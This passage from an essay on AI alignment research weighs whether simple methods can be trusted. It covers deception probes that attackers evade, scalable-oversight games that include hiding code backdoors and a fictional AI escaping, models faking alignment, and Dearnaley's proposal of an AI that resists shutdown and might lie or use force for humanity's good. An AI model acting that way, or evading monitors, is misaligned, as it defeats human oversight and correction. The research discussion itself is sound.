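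None of these detectors is safe against a determined attacker. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42.5% of them, only slightly fewer than the simplest probe did. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Are models linear enough for simple tools?

Leong attributed the success of simple tools to networks storing many features as directions, perhaps because this makes them easy for later layers to read. Later evidence mostly supports him. Linear probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly in DeepMind's experiment, and Kumar found that a small neural network, which can recognise more complicated patterns, barely improved on a weighted sum.

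Whether a feature is linear can depend on how someone describes it. One of Leong's examples was a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for linear representations of black and white pieces and failed to find them. Neel Nanda then found a linear representation of "my colour", the colour of the player about to move. A piece is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it isn't mine and white is to move. No weighted sum of "mine" and "black to move" can give the right colour for all four combinations. The first researchers could have wrongly concluded from their failed search that the model had no simple representation of the board.

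Kumar reports that deception is not a single direction, but part of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. One test used only the direction in which activations varied most, and its AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80. An ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, though, and Kumar's probes detected factual lies almost perfectly. The test therefore shows that the useful direction was not the most prominent one. That would be a problem for contrast-consistent search, which tends to find whatever is most prominent. The probes' failure on other kinds of deception is better evidence that no single direction covers them all.

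Linear probes are also easy to misread because they are flexible. If a layer has more numbers than there are training examples, some set of weights will almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Kumar's largest model has 5,376 numbers per token, and each probe was trained on 1,200 examples. The probes' success on held-out examples shows that they learned a real difference between the two sets, but not whether that difference was deception, the wording of the instruction or something else.

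### Which tools lasted?

Of the four tools, only the classifier behind the lie detector has become a practical safety measure, and its input is now activations instead of answers to questions. Sparse autoencoders and activation addition are still useful in research, though simpler alternatives usually beat them on practical tasks. Contrast-consistent search did not last as a way to find truth. The linear world models are harder to judge as tools because they were discoveries about how networks store information.

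Simplicity doesn't explain this pattern. Contrast-consistent search and an ordinary linear probe use the same formula, a weighted sum converted into a probability. Yet the ordinary probe became a commercial safeguard, while contrast-consistent search detected the word "banana" instead of a review's sentiment. The difference is that the ordinary probe learns from examples labelled by people. Labels also helped sparse autoencoders in *AxBench*, where choosing features with labelled examples instead of by their published names raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Prompting, the best steering method, is the easiest to describe, but it relies on what the model has learned about following instructions.

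People can only label examples when they know the right answer. Contrast-consistent search attracted so much interest because it was supposed to work on questions nobody can answer. A probe trained on lies that people can recognise may also detect lies they can't, but Kumar's results give little reason to assume so.

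## Can a simple method cope with complex values and more capable models?

Each of the probes that worked detects one narrow thing, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. An alignment method for a general-purpose system has to cover far more, and some researchers doubt that a simple method can, because they think human values are too complicated for any short description. Others agree that nobody can write human values down, but conclude that developers should therefore use a simple, general method and let the model learn the complicated part from data.

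### Why a short description might fail

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky considers an AI whose developers must finish its goals before switching it on, and which can learn nothing more from people afterwards. He argues that goals that would produce a good future would take a large amount of data to write down, and that any goal short enough to fit on a page of code would lead to a future people did not want.

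His main evidence is a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. These values do not seem to reduce to one another. Giving people slightly more freedom may make them slightly happier, so an AI with limited abilities and the goal of increasing happiness might give people more freedom. A very powerful AI with the same goal could produce more happiness by creating as many brains as possible and setting each to maximum happiness.

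Yudkowsky also argues from the fact that most long strings of data have no shorter description. Fewer than one in 10^24 random strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990. Frankena's list is better evidence than this counting argument, which has the same weakness as the one Belrose and Pope attacked. Evolution and culture produced human values, so they are not a random string, and a simple process can have complicated results. Yudkowsky concedes that a small program might in principle find human values by re-running evolution many times, but it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard billions of thinking beings.

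Yudkowsky also suggests that value is fragile, so that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description of value might achieve none of the value, rather than 95% of it. His earlier essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) gives examples of what could be missing. An AI that lacked only our dislike of repetition might replay one ideal experience forever. An AI that valued the feeling of discovery but not real discoveries might produce only the feeling. An AI that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries in a universe with nobody to enjoy them.

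The thesis also predicts that moral training will generalise badly. Yudkowsky thinks finding the truth has a simple core, preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, and that this is why brains that evolved to find fruit could later work out how planets move. He thinks ethics has no such core, so a model trained on three kinds of moral problem may fail on a fourth. If it seemed to succeed, he would suspect it had learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training on ethical advice did carry over to very different situations, which counts somewhat against his view. But a model that had learned to please its trainers might have got the same scores.

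### Ashby's law

A related objection comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, discussed a law that limits what any regulator can do, and linked it to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states it as

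V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses, V(E) the variety of the outcomes, and K the variety that passive buffering absorbs. If we measure variety in bits, 16 equally likely disturbances have 4 bits and a regulator with four possible responses has 2. Without buffering, at least 2 bits remain, so there will be at least four different outcomes where the designer wanted one. The reason is that a regulator that responds identically to two different disturbances will get two different results.

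Principia Cybernetica rejects the common short version of the law of requisite variety, that a controller must be at least as varied as whatever it controls, because it leaves out buffering. If the short version were true, a simple method could never control a complex model. Yet a bacterium copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

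The law also concerns the number of responses, not the length of the rule that selects them. The addition procedure children learn at school is short, but it gives the right answer to all 100 million four-digit problems. A short training method can likewise produce a model that responds differently to every prompt.

Ashby's law is a more serious problem for the people who supervise training. If a labeler can't tell a sound proof from one with a subtle flaw, she will give both the same mark, and the model won't learn from her marks to prefer the sound one. A longer training procedure that relies on the same marks has the same problem.

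### Pointing to values

Yudkowsky allows for one kind of simple solution, which he calls "meta". An AI might start with an instruction to find out what people value instead of a description of those values. The instruction can be short even if the values are complex.

Language models have made it more plausible that a simple method can cope with complex values. According to Transformer, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Yann LeCun and others were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values. Leading systems of the time learned by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did when it mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, whereas language models learn from what people have written. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at Redwood Research, says that pretraining gives a model that "understands human values fairly innately". If a model already has a concept of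 what is good for people, an alignment method only has to select it. In Carlsmith's example of a model with a million billion concepts, selecting one would take 50 bits of information.

But a model can understand values without acting on them, as a con artist understands honesty. A pointer can also pick out the wrong concept, such as "what people approve of" instead of "what is good for people". A short pointer is no safer in this respect, because a small error can make it pick out a different concept.

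### How much would a small error cost?

Katja Grace doubts that value is as fragile as people have traditionally argued. In the usual examples, someone writes down a description of a good future and forgets something essential, such as consciousness. Grace compares this to describing a face by hand and forgetting the nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on pictures of faces also makes errors, but rarely one like that. She expects a learned idea of human flourishing to be much closer to the truth than a written one.

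Grace also thinks the argument relies on an AI taking over suddenly and keeping its values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can keep correcting them, and the important question is whether they can do so faster than the systems gain influence. Law and social pressure already restrain companies and individuals whose aims differ from everyone else's, though she finds the present situation fairly alarming too.

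An invented example shows why an AI's power matters so much. Suppose the value of a society is its freedom multiplied by its happiness, and there are 10 units to divide between them. The best division is 5 and 5, for a value of 25. An AI has learned to add the two instead of multiplying them, and gives happiness 1% more weight. If it can move only one unit from the best division, it moves that unit from freedom to happiness, and the value falls by 4% to 24. If it controls all 10 units, it puts them all into happiness, and the value falls to zero.

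The AI's error is the same in both cases, so how fragile value is depends on how far the AI can optimize and whether anyone can stop it. This also limits the comparison with faces. A learned concept of a face may work very well on ordinary pictures, but a system that searches for the highest-scoring picture will tend to find pictures that the concept gets wrong.

### Following a specification instead

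In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues that the main target should be "robust reasonable compliance" rather than human values. Where a written specification is clear, the AI would follow it exactly. Elsewhere, it would do what ordinary people, such as a jury, would find reasonable. It would appeal to higher moral principles only to fill gaps. Barak points out that no country derives its laws from a few axioms. American laws and regulations run to hundreds of thousands of pages, and courts settle the conflicts between them.

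The idea is easy to state, but the specification is very long. Its advantage is that people can read, dispute and amend it, which they cannot do with values stored in a network. To apply the word "reasonable", the model must still learn a complicated concept from people. A mistake about that concept should do less harm if the model uses it only where the specification is unclear.

Barak accepts that compliance has drawbacks. An AI of this kind would not do what Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when the Soviet officer decided that a warning of American missiles was false and did not report an attack. Someone could also write a specification that required an AI to do as much harm as possible. Barak says that researchers don't yet know how to make compliance reliable when an adversary controls some of what the AI reads.

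### One principle or many?

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested how short a written target could be. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's version of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judges responses using a written constitution. One set of principles targeted five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation. Another set contained nine phrasings of a single instruction to prefer whatever was best for humanity. In the cleanest comparison, the reward models for the two sets learned from the same questions and responses, so only the principles differed.

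The general principle did nearly as well as the specific ones on some traits. It did worst on the trait of an AI system insisting on having its own identity, perhaps because this has little obvious connection with the good of humanity. On that trait, the reward model using the general principle preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For traits like these, the principle worked only in the largest of the five models tested, with 175 billion parameters, so in this experiment a simple target became more practical as models became more capable.

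When Kundu and colleagues trained a chatbot on the general principle alone, it became steadily less helpful. After they added 97,706 human comparisons of helpfulness, crowdworkers judged it nearly as helpful and harmless as a chatbot trained with more specific principles about harm. The shortest constitution therefore needed a second source of feedback. These tests also mostly measured what models said about power and survival, not what the models would do to gain power or survive.

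The model decides what "good for humanity" means, which Kundu and colleagues call a "potentially huge problem." The model's interpretation depends on its pretraining text and may vary with language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that a bias in that interpretation may be hard to detect before the system is in use.

Research on robots provides some evidence about robustness. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put constitutions of many lengths into the prompts of models that judged whether an instruction was undesirable. They say that very short constitutions depend more on the underlying model being well-intentioned, and they found that long, prescriptive ones held up better when the model was compromised. With the best constitution, the models' judgments matched people's 84.3% of the time. Automatically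 amending another constitution raised its score from 68.7% to 80.6% and tended to make the rules more general. The researchers conclude that the best length is somewhere in the middle.

Researchers still use both approaches. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) includes "Do what is best for humanity" as a baseline for robots and calls it very effective. *C3AI* (2025) cut a list of 58 Anthropic principles to 15 before training a model on them. Anthropic's current constitution for Claude is neither a single line nor a plain list of rules, and the experiments by Li and colleagues also favoured something longer than bare rules.

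### The Bitter Lesson

The case for simple methods at scale comes from the history of AI. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Chess researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton says that built-in knowledge always helps at first, then stops helping and can hold back progress.

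Sutton also calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex," so he and Yudkowsky agree that this content is too complicated to write by hand. Sutton concludes that developers should build in only methods that can discover this complexity, an approach Yudkowsky would call meta.

Sutton's examples support methods that can be stated simply. They provide little support for simple learned rules, because the systems that performed better were often harder to understand than the ones they replaced. The examples also compare systems by performance rather than by how safely they failed.

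### Aligning a model through its training data

Roger Dearnaley applies the Bitter Lesson to alignment. He argues that fine-tuning and RLHF make bad behaviour less likely without removing it. He cites a proof that a suitable prompt can make a model very likely to do anything it can still do, and that further training can only make the required prompt longer. He would therefore align models during pretraining, by replacing web text with synthetic text.

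In the simplest version, every person and machine in the training text would care most about humanity's well-being. A model trained only on such text would hardly know how to imitate anyone with other motives, and developers would not need RLHF afterwards. Dearnaley himself rejects this version because the model would never have encountered real people, who are often selfish. When it did, it might misunderstand them, treat them as impostors or try to change their nature.

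In his revised version, humans behave as they really do, and AIs always act for the good of humanity. One pair of markers shows where an AI is speaking or acting, and another shows where an AI is quoting a human. Whenever a human does something bad out of selfishness, an AI narrator explains what is wrong with it. When people use the finished model, ordinary software starts every response in the AI's voice and stops the response if the model starts to leave that voice. The model can then understand selfishness without speaking as a selfish person, except in a marked quotation.

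Dearnaley supports the plan with earlier research on much smaller models, which found that labelling bad text throughout pretraining worked better than filtering it out. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, but training an ordinary pretrained model on them is a much smaller change than Dearnaley proposes.

The plan is fairly simple to state, but it moves most of the difficulty into the dataset. Dearnaley estimates that a model with human-level abilities would need up to a quadrillion tokens, or about 10 billion books. Hiring human authors to write them would cost about $100 trillion, while he estimates that having language models write and repeatedly check the text would cost about $40 billion at GPT-4o's prices. People could read only a tiny fraction of it, so the safety argument would depend on other models having written and checked it correctly.

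The markers are another weak point. The software can block a marker that shows a change of voice, but it can't detect unmarked selfish reasoning in the AI's voice. Dearnaley calls this a clear failure and wants developers to test for it. He also suggests having several copies of the model check one another. If each copy acts on human motives 1% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three would do so about 0.03% of the time. The errors probably would not be independent if the copies were trained on the same flawed data.

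Dearnaley and Barak also disagree about what an AI should be aligned to. Dearnaley wants the AI to have one fundamental goal, because two goals can conflict. His AI would accept being shut down only if someone convinced it that it was faulty and endangering humanity. It might also lie or use force if it judged that this would benefit humanity overall. Barak worries about this kind of reasoning and wants the AI to follow the specification instead.

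### Spending computation on safety

*The Sweet Lesson* applies Sutton's idea differently, proposing that a safety method should work better as developers use more computation, rather than that it should be simple. For example, a longer debate between two models should make a judge more confident that the winner is honest, and an AI with more time to reason about a written policy should follow it better. The post adds that the method must also be safe in the limit it approaches as computation increases.

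RLHF shows why that condition matters, since long training can raise the reward model's score while the responses get worse. A reader of the post points out that a larger reward model narrows this gap. More computation therefore helps or harms depending on whether developers use it to judge responses or to search for high-scoring ones.

The analogy with chess is also weakest here. A chess program gets a reliable result after every game, even if its programmers don't understand its moves. Speech researchers can compare a program's output with a correct transcript. Search and learning made good use of more computation in these cases because they had an accurate target. In alignment, it is often unclear whether the target is accurate. Barak similarly argues that aviation engineers can track a single outcome, whether the aircraft landed safely, but a general AI system can go wrong in too many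 ways for that.

The Bitter Lesson is a good reason to prefer general methods when developers can check the results. It is a much weaker reason once models produce work that people can't reliably judge, because more computation then makes the model better at satisfying a judge who may be wrong.

### Supervising a stronger system

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes scalable oversight research as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works as the gap between the two systems grows. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it. They measured the models' general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. A player rated 400 Elo points above another is expected to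 win about 10 games out of 11.

The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed against an AI 400 points more capable than the first trusted overseer. They allowed for several steps, with each overseer checking a slightly stronger model that then becomes the next overseer. The table gives the estimated success rate in each game with the best number of steps.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
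|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that a model has put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The estimates fall further as the capability gap widens.

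Splitting a large capability gap into smaller steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose that ability helps overseers and opponents equally, that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and that the final AI is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. Under the formula Engels and colleagues use, a single step, which is the simplest arrangement, succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, and all four succeed 33% of the time. With eight, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all eight succeed only 27% of the time, which is worse than four steps but still better than one.

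However, a single step works best if the opponent has the advantage at equal ability. The choice of task therefore matters more than the number of steps. In Debate, stronger judges did better and stronger debaters were no more successful against them, which is what a developer would want. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped opponents more than overseers. Stronger opponents were no better at hiding a backdoor, but they more often wrote one that worked.

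Engels and colleagues call their games simplified. The opponents misbehaved because they were prompted to, and the estimates assume that failures at different steps are independent. The games also used models from early 2025 or before, such as GPT-4o. The percentages are too uncertain to apply to a real laboratory, but they don't support trusting a weaker overseer by default.

Researchers were more hopeful in 2026, though not about this problem. Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argues that developers can learn from many failed attempts at alignment, because AI has improved smoothly and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Ryan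 Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, written when GPT-4 was current, suggested that each generation of models might need harder techniques than the last. If so, developers can start with simple methods and add to them when they fail, as Garriga-Alonso's argument would allow. Barak doubts that a safety method will work on future models if it shows no sign of working on current ones, so an early failure would be a useful warning. However, this approach works only for failures that someone notices.

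## Can anyone tell in advance whether a method is simple enough to trust?

A developer who starts with a simple method and plans to add to it when it fails has to decide how far to trust it before that happens. No existing measure of simplicity can settle this, because the measures depend on how someone describes the method or mostly track its size, and they rank the same methods differently. Tests are more informative, but they are weaker evidence when the next model is much more capable than the ones tested.

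### Description length

The most precise measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints an object and then stops. As Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) point out in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, the digits of π look random but contain very little information in this sense, because a short program can print any number of them.

The length depends on the programming language, within limits. Suppose a Java program prints a certain text. A Lisp program can print the same text by running the Java program through a translator, so the shortest Lisp program is longer by at most the length of the translator. For any two general-purpose languages,

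|K₁ − K₂| ≤ C,

where K₁ and K₂ are the object's complexities in the two languages, and C depends on the languages but not on the object.

A translator of 100,000 bits hardly matters for an object a billion bits long, but descriptions of alignment methods are short. If one method takes 2,000 bits in some language and another takes 2,500, the theorem allows the second to be shorter in a different language. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls this a fundamental problem for short sequences, since for any sequence there is some machine on which its complexity is minimal. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) adds that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice. Programmers routinely change the language in this way. Once somebody has packaged RLHF in a library, a single line of code can run it, and that line shows none of the twenty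 or more details that Huang and colleagues listed.

A trained network is big enough for the choice of language to matter less, but nobody can compute its complexity. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any text. A short program could then use it to go through all possible texts in order and print the first with a complexity above a billion bits. Together, the two programs would describe that text in far fewer than a billion bits, which contradicts its complexity being above a billion.

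Ordinary compression software gives an upper limit on complexity, but Grünwald and Vitányi say there is generally no way to tell whether this limit is close to the true value. Compressing a network can therefore show that it is simpler than its size suggests, but not that it is complex, because the software may have missed a shorter description.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found the same dependence on language in ordinary reasoning. He invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and examined before a certain future time, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But an emerald first examined after that time would be green under the first rule and blue under the second.

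Whether "grue" seems artificial depends on the language a person grew up with. It seems artificial to us because its definition mentions a time. People who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen" (which covers things examined before that time and found blue, and all other things if they are green), would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the time, and otherwise bleen". To them, "green" would be the artificial word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that the two languages are symmetrical, so nothing in their grammar or meaning shows which words are suitable for prediction.

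Safety tests have the same problem. Every test a model passes supports both "this model is honest" and "this model is honest until it can escape", and nobody knows which rule is shorter in the terms a network uses.

Goodman's own answer was that people prefer "green" because they have used it in many more past predictions. A developer can likewise prefer concepts and methods with a long record. This is sensible, but it gives little guidance about behaviour that only a more capable model could show, because that behaviour has no record.

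Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, starts from an extreme version of the problem, in which someone defines a symbol Ξ to stand for all the laws of a theory and then writes the theory as Ξ = 0. Anyone who judged theories by their number of hypotheses would have to count this as one. Scorzato proposes requiring every theory to name some directly measurable quantities, and comparing only formulations that allow the same measurements with the same precision.

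This rules out "grue" because a single direct measurement has to give one connected range of values. Suppose a jeweller examines a green emerald at almost exactly the critical time, with a clock that may be a minute fast or slow. She can report the colour and time as one small range. But if she has to report whether the stone is grue, she can say only that it is grue or bleen. Those are two separate ranges, so she has not measured grueness directly.

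Scorzato's proposal explains how scientists choose between theories. It doesn't aim to prove that the chosen theories will keep succeeding, which a developer would want to know before trusting a method. It also requires something that can be measured directly, and there is no agreed way to measure honesty in a language model. For example, the deception probes that Kumar tested may have responded only to an instruction to lie.

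### Counting code, assumptions and parts

Software engineers have tried for decades to predict from a program's structure where its faults will be. One common measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a program, so each "if" adds to it. Other measures count how many parts of the program a given part uses.

El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, tested whether a set of such measures could predict which classes in a large telecommunications program contained faults that caused failures in use. Classes are the units into which programmers divide code. At first several measures seemed to predict the faulty classes, as earlier studies had found. But long classes have more of what the measures count and also more faults, and after the researchers allowed for class length, none of the measures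 predicted which classes were faulty.

Later results are mixed. Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021), in *Does class size matter?*, examined seven measures in 23 software systems. Size consistently explained part of the link with faults for only one measure, the number of other classes that a class depends on. For most of the others, whether size explained any of the link varied by system. Controlling for size can also hide a real effect. If tangled code takes more lines to write, and more lines mean more faults, then comparing only programs of equal length leaves out the faults that tangling caused by adding lines. Still, *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) reports that even researchers whose studies favour other measures accept size as the most important one.

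None of these measures covers instructions written in ordinary language, which now control much of what AI software does. In *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 52 measures on 118 components of open-source programs built around language models. After allowing for code size, only ten correlated significantly with signs of maintenance effort, such as the number of bug fixes. The best two were the number of separate memory stores a component manages (correlation 0.40) and the number of places where it calls a language model (0.38).

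Xu and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.06 when they counted branches in the code, but 0.27 when they counted conditional instructions in the prompts, such as "if the input is ambiguous, ask for clarification". Two or three of the 52 measures they tested would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, but the best two also worked on 20 components from six projects that the researchers had not used before. Still, a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation that remains after allowing for size. That may help a manager decide which components to review first, but it is little use for judging any single one.

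An alignment method often includes text, such as a constitution or instructions for a grader, so counting lines of code would understate its complexity. Bug fixes also reveal little about the problems that worry alignment researchers most. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, the training code worked as intended, but the models still differed in whether they admitted failure.

Another weakness of counting the assumptions in a safety argument is that people can count only the ones they have noticed. The argument for contrast-consistent search, for example, had an unstated assumption that nobody examined until Farquhar and colleagues disproved it.

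Ratings by experts or language models can reflect things that no formula counts. But Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate each method from a written description, so a method that used a complicated ready-made component might look simple if the description merely named it. Anyone who relies on such ratings should check whether they predict failures in new methods after allowing for size, as Xu and colleagues did with their measures.

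### Three methods ranked five ways

Philosophers of science have a smaller version of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes a theory's elegance, which depends on how few and concise its principles are, from its parsimony, which depends on how many kinds of thing it assumes exist. Philosophers debate how the two are related.

Alignment methods can be simple in five senses, and their ranking depends on which sense is used. The table ranks RLHF, debate and Dearnaley's plan to train a model only on synthetic text in which AIs act for the good of humanity. A rank of 1 means simplest.

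| Sense of "simple" | RLHF | Debate | Synthetic data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mechanism | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Safety argument | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Learned rule | 1= | 1= | 3 |
| Target | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The synthetic-data plan fits in one sentence. Its training mechanism is also the simplest, since the model only has to predict text. Debate probably has the most complicated mechanism, because it needs most of what RLHF needs plus a second debater.

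Debate does better on its safety argument, which rests mainly on two assumptions: that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, and that a model trained to win debates honestly will be honest elsewhere. The synthetic-data plan needs at least three: that the models that wrote the text made no systematic mistakes, that the text contains no selfish reasoning in the AI's voice, and that the trained model will behave like the AIs described in the text. RLHF needs at least the four assumptions about labelers, the preference formula, the reward model and new prompts.

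The ranks for the learned rule are guesses, because nobody can read the rule that any of these methods teaches. RLHF and debate both adjust an existing model and might teach it something as short as "say what the judge will approve of". The synthetic-data plan has to teach a new network everything it knows. The target is true answers for debate, the labelers' preferences for RLHF, and the good of humanity for the synthetic-data plan. The last target is the most complex.

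Other people could defend different ranks. If the mechanism includes the models that write and check a quadrillion tokens, the synthetic-data plan falls from first place to last in that row. If the argument for debate also has to assume that the debaters don't collude and that judges can follow them, it needs four assumptions, the same number as RLHF. Averaging the rows doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the result depends on how they are weighted. Debate has the best average rank in the table, but doubling the weight on the statement and mechanism rows would put the synthetic-data plan first. A developer worried about programming mistakes has good reason to care most about the mechanism, while one worried about deception should care more about the safety argument.

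### Ideas that look simple afterwards

Even if researchers agreed on how to rank methods by simplicity, they still wouldn't know which of the simple ones work. Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that turned out to be reliable. He thinks researchers with this book could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without it, he expects them to rely on complicated, fragile ideas and to get no second chance after the first serious failure.

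He draws a comparison with a change in the design of neural networks. Each unit in a network adds up its inputs and passes the total, *x*, through a function. For decades, most networks used a sigmoid function such as 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Training sends corrections backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies the correction by the slope of its function. The slope of this sigmoid is never more than 0.25, so after ten layers the slopes alone can shrink a correction to less than a millionth of its original size. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces the sigmoid with max(*x*, 0). Its slope is 1 whenever *x* is positive, so it passes the correction on without shrinking it.

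It was easy to see in advance that ReLU was simple, but much harder to see that it would work. A step function, which gives 0 for negative totals and 1 for positive ones, is about as simple, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so a network that used it would receive no corrections during training. There was also a reasonable objection to ReLU. Its slope is zero for negative totals, so a unit can get stuck and stop learning. Researchers settled the question by training networks with ReLU, and a failed experiment did little harm.

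A textbook of successful ideas would also exaggerate the value of simplicity, because it would leave out the failures. Suppose researchers try 200 simple ideas, of which 10% work, and 50 complicated ideas, of which 20% work. The textbook would contain 20 simple ideas and 10 complicated ones. A reader might conclude that simple ideas are more likely to work, although the complicated ones were twice as likely to. People also tend to find shorter ways of stating an idea once they understand it, so some of the simple ideas in the book may have started out complicated.

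In an online discussion of MIRI's research, one participant said MIRI was looking for solutions that are simple in the way relativity is, but thought even the right questions were hard to find. A critic replied that people who dismiss a simple proposal should first show exactly how it fails, if necessary with working code for a small agent in a small environment. If they add complexity without knowing what is wrong with the simple version, they will probably add the wrong kind.

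The critic's rule is good for any failure that a small environment can reproduce. But Yudkowsky expects many of the worst failures to appear only in systems that are already dangerous. For example, a model might change its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. He suggests researchers could try to produce such problems early, in weaker systems, but doubts they would think of every problem or that their solutions would still work later.

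### Sound proposals among plausible ones

Plausible proposals may also greatly outnumber sound ones. One forum user imagined an elegant but complicated solution that the field's best-known researchers could find no flaw in. It makes a weak AI behave well but fails disastrously in a superintelligent one. The user guessed that dozens of such false solutions exist for every true one.

Others asked where that number came from, since no one can count unnoticed flaws. One researcher accepted that a superintelligence could find a plan that would fool him, but was less sure that such a plan would turn up early in a search that wasn't aimed at fooling anyone.

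In another discussion, about using AI systems to do alignment research, a participant tried to quantify the problem. Of all possible documents of 10,000 bits, perhaps 2^200 are alignment proposals that would look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 are correct. A document chosen at random from the promising ones would have one chance in 2^100 of being correct, which is less than one in a million trillion trillion. Choosing the documents that look best would not help, because they all look good already. The system that writes them would need some other way to aim for correct proposals.

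The numbers are invented, and the argument has the same weakness as the counting argument about scheming, because nobody picks proposals at random. One reply was that the argument would apply equally to people. Almost all promising work by human researchers would then be wrong, which seems only partly true. Someone answered that people know something about how they reached a conclusion, and that an audience can learn to check their reasoning as well as the result. An AI system might reason so differently that it would find it easier to invent a convincing line of reasoning than to follow one.

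Estimating how often reviewers make mistakes is more useful. Suppose 5% of serious proposals are sound, and reviewers approve 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. About a third of the approved proposals are then sound. If complicated proposals hide their flaws better, so that reviewers approve 30% of the unsound ones, the share falls to 14%. If an AI system has learned to write proposals that reviewers like, and reviewers approve 60% of the unsound ones, the share falls to 7%.

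The best reason to prefer a simple method before anyone has tested it is probably that simplicity can make flaws easier to catch, even though it doesn't make the method sound. This advantage depends on whether reviewers can see the part that is simple. A short training recipe doesn't help them find a flaw in what the network has learned.

More time for review should also help. One participant in the discussion guessed that 2^300 proposals would be persuasive in a quick judgement during training, but only 2^150 would be if an expert studied each one for five years. That would still leave 2^50 persuasive proposals for every correct one, though the guess also assumes that the expert is no better at recognising the truth than at resisting persuasion.

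Cryptography has a long record of this sort of review. In the same discussion, one participant guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning what attacks a good cipher must withstand, and pointed out that nobody has proved it secure. Another thought that recognising a good cipher was still clearly easier than inventing one. Both could be right, because judging a cipher may be easy once a field has spent decades collecting attacks. Alignment researchers have had much less time to do that.

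Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on how well experts can choose a method without testing it. They collected 30 ideas covering seven failures, such as sycophancy, from 28 researchers. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of these failures. For three of the seven failures, none of the experts' ideas improved every safety benchmark without a significant loss of general ability. This suggests that an expert's first choice needs testing, but it is weak evidence of how good the experts are at research, because they could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

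### What tests can show beforehand

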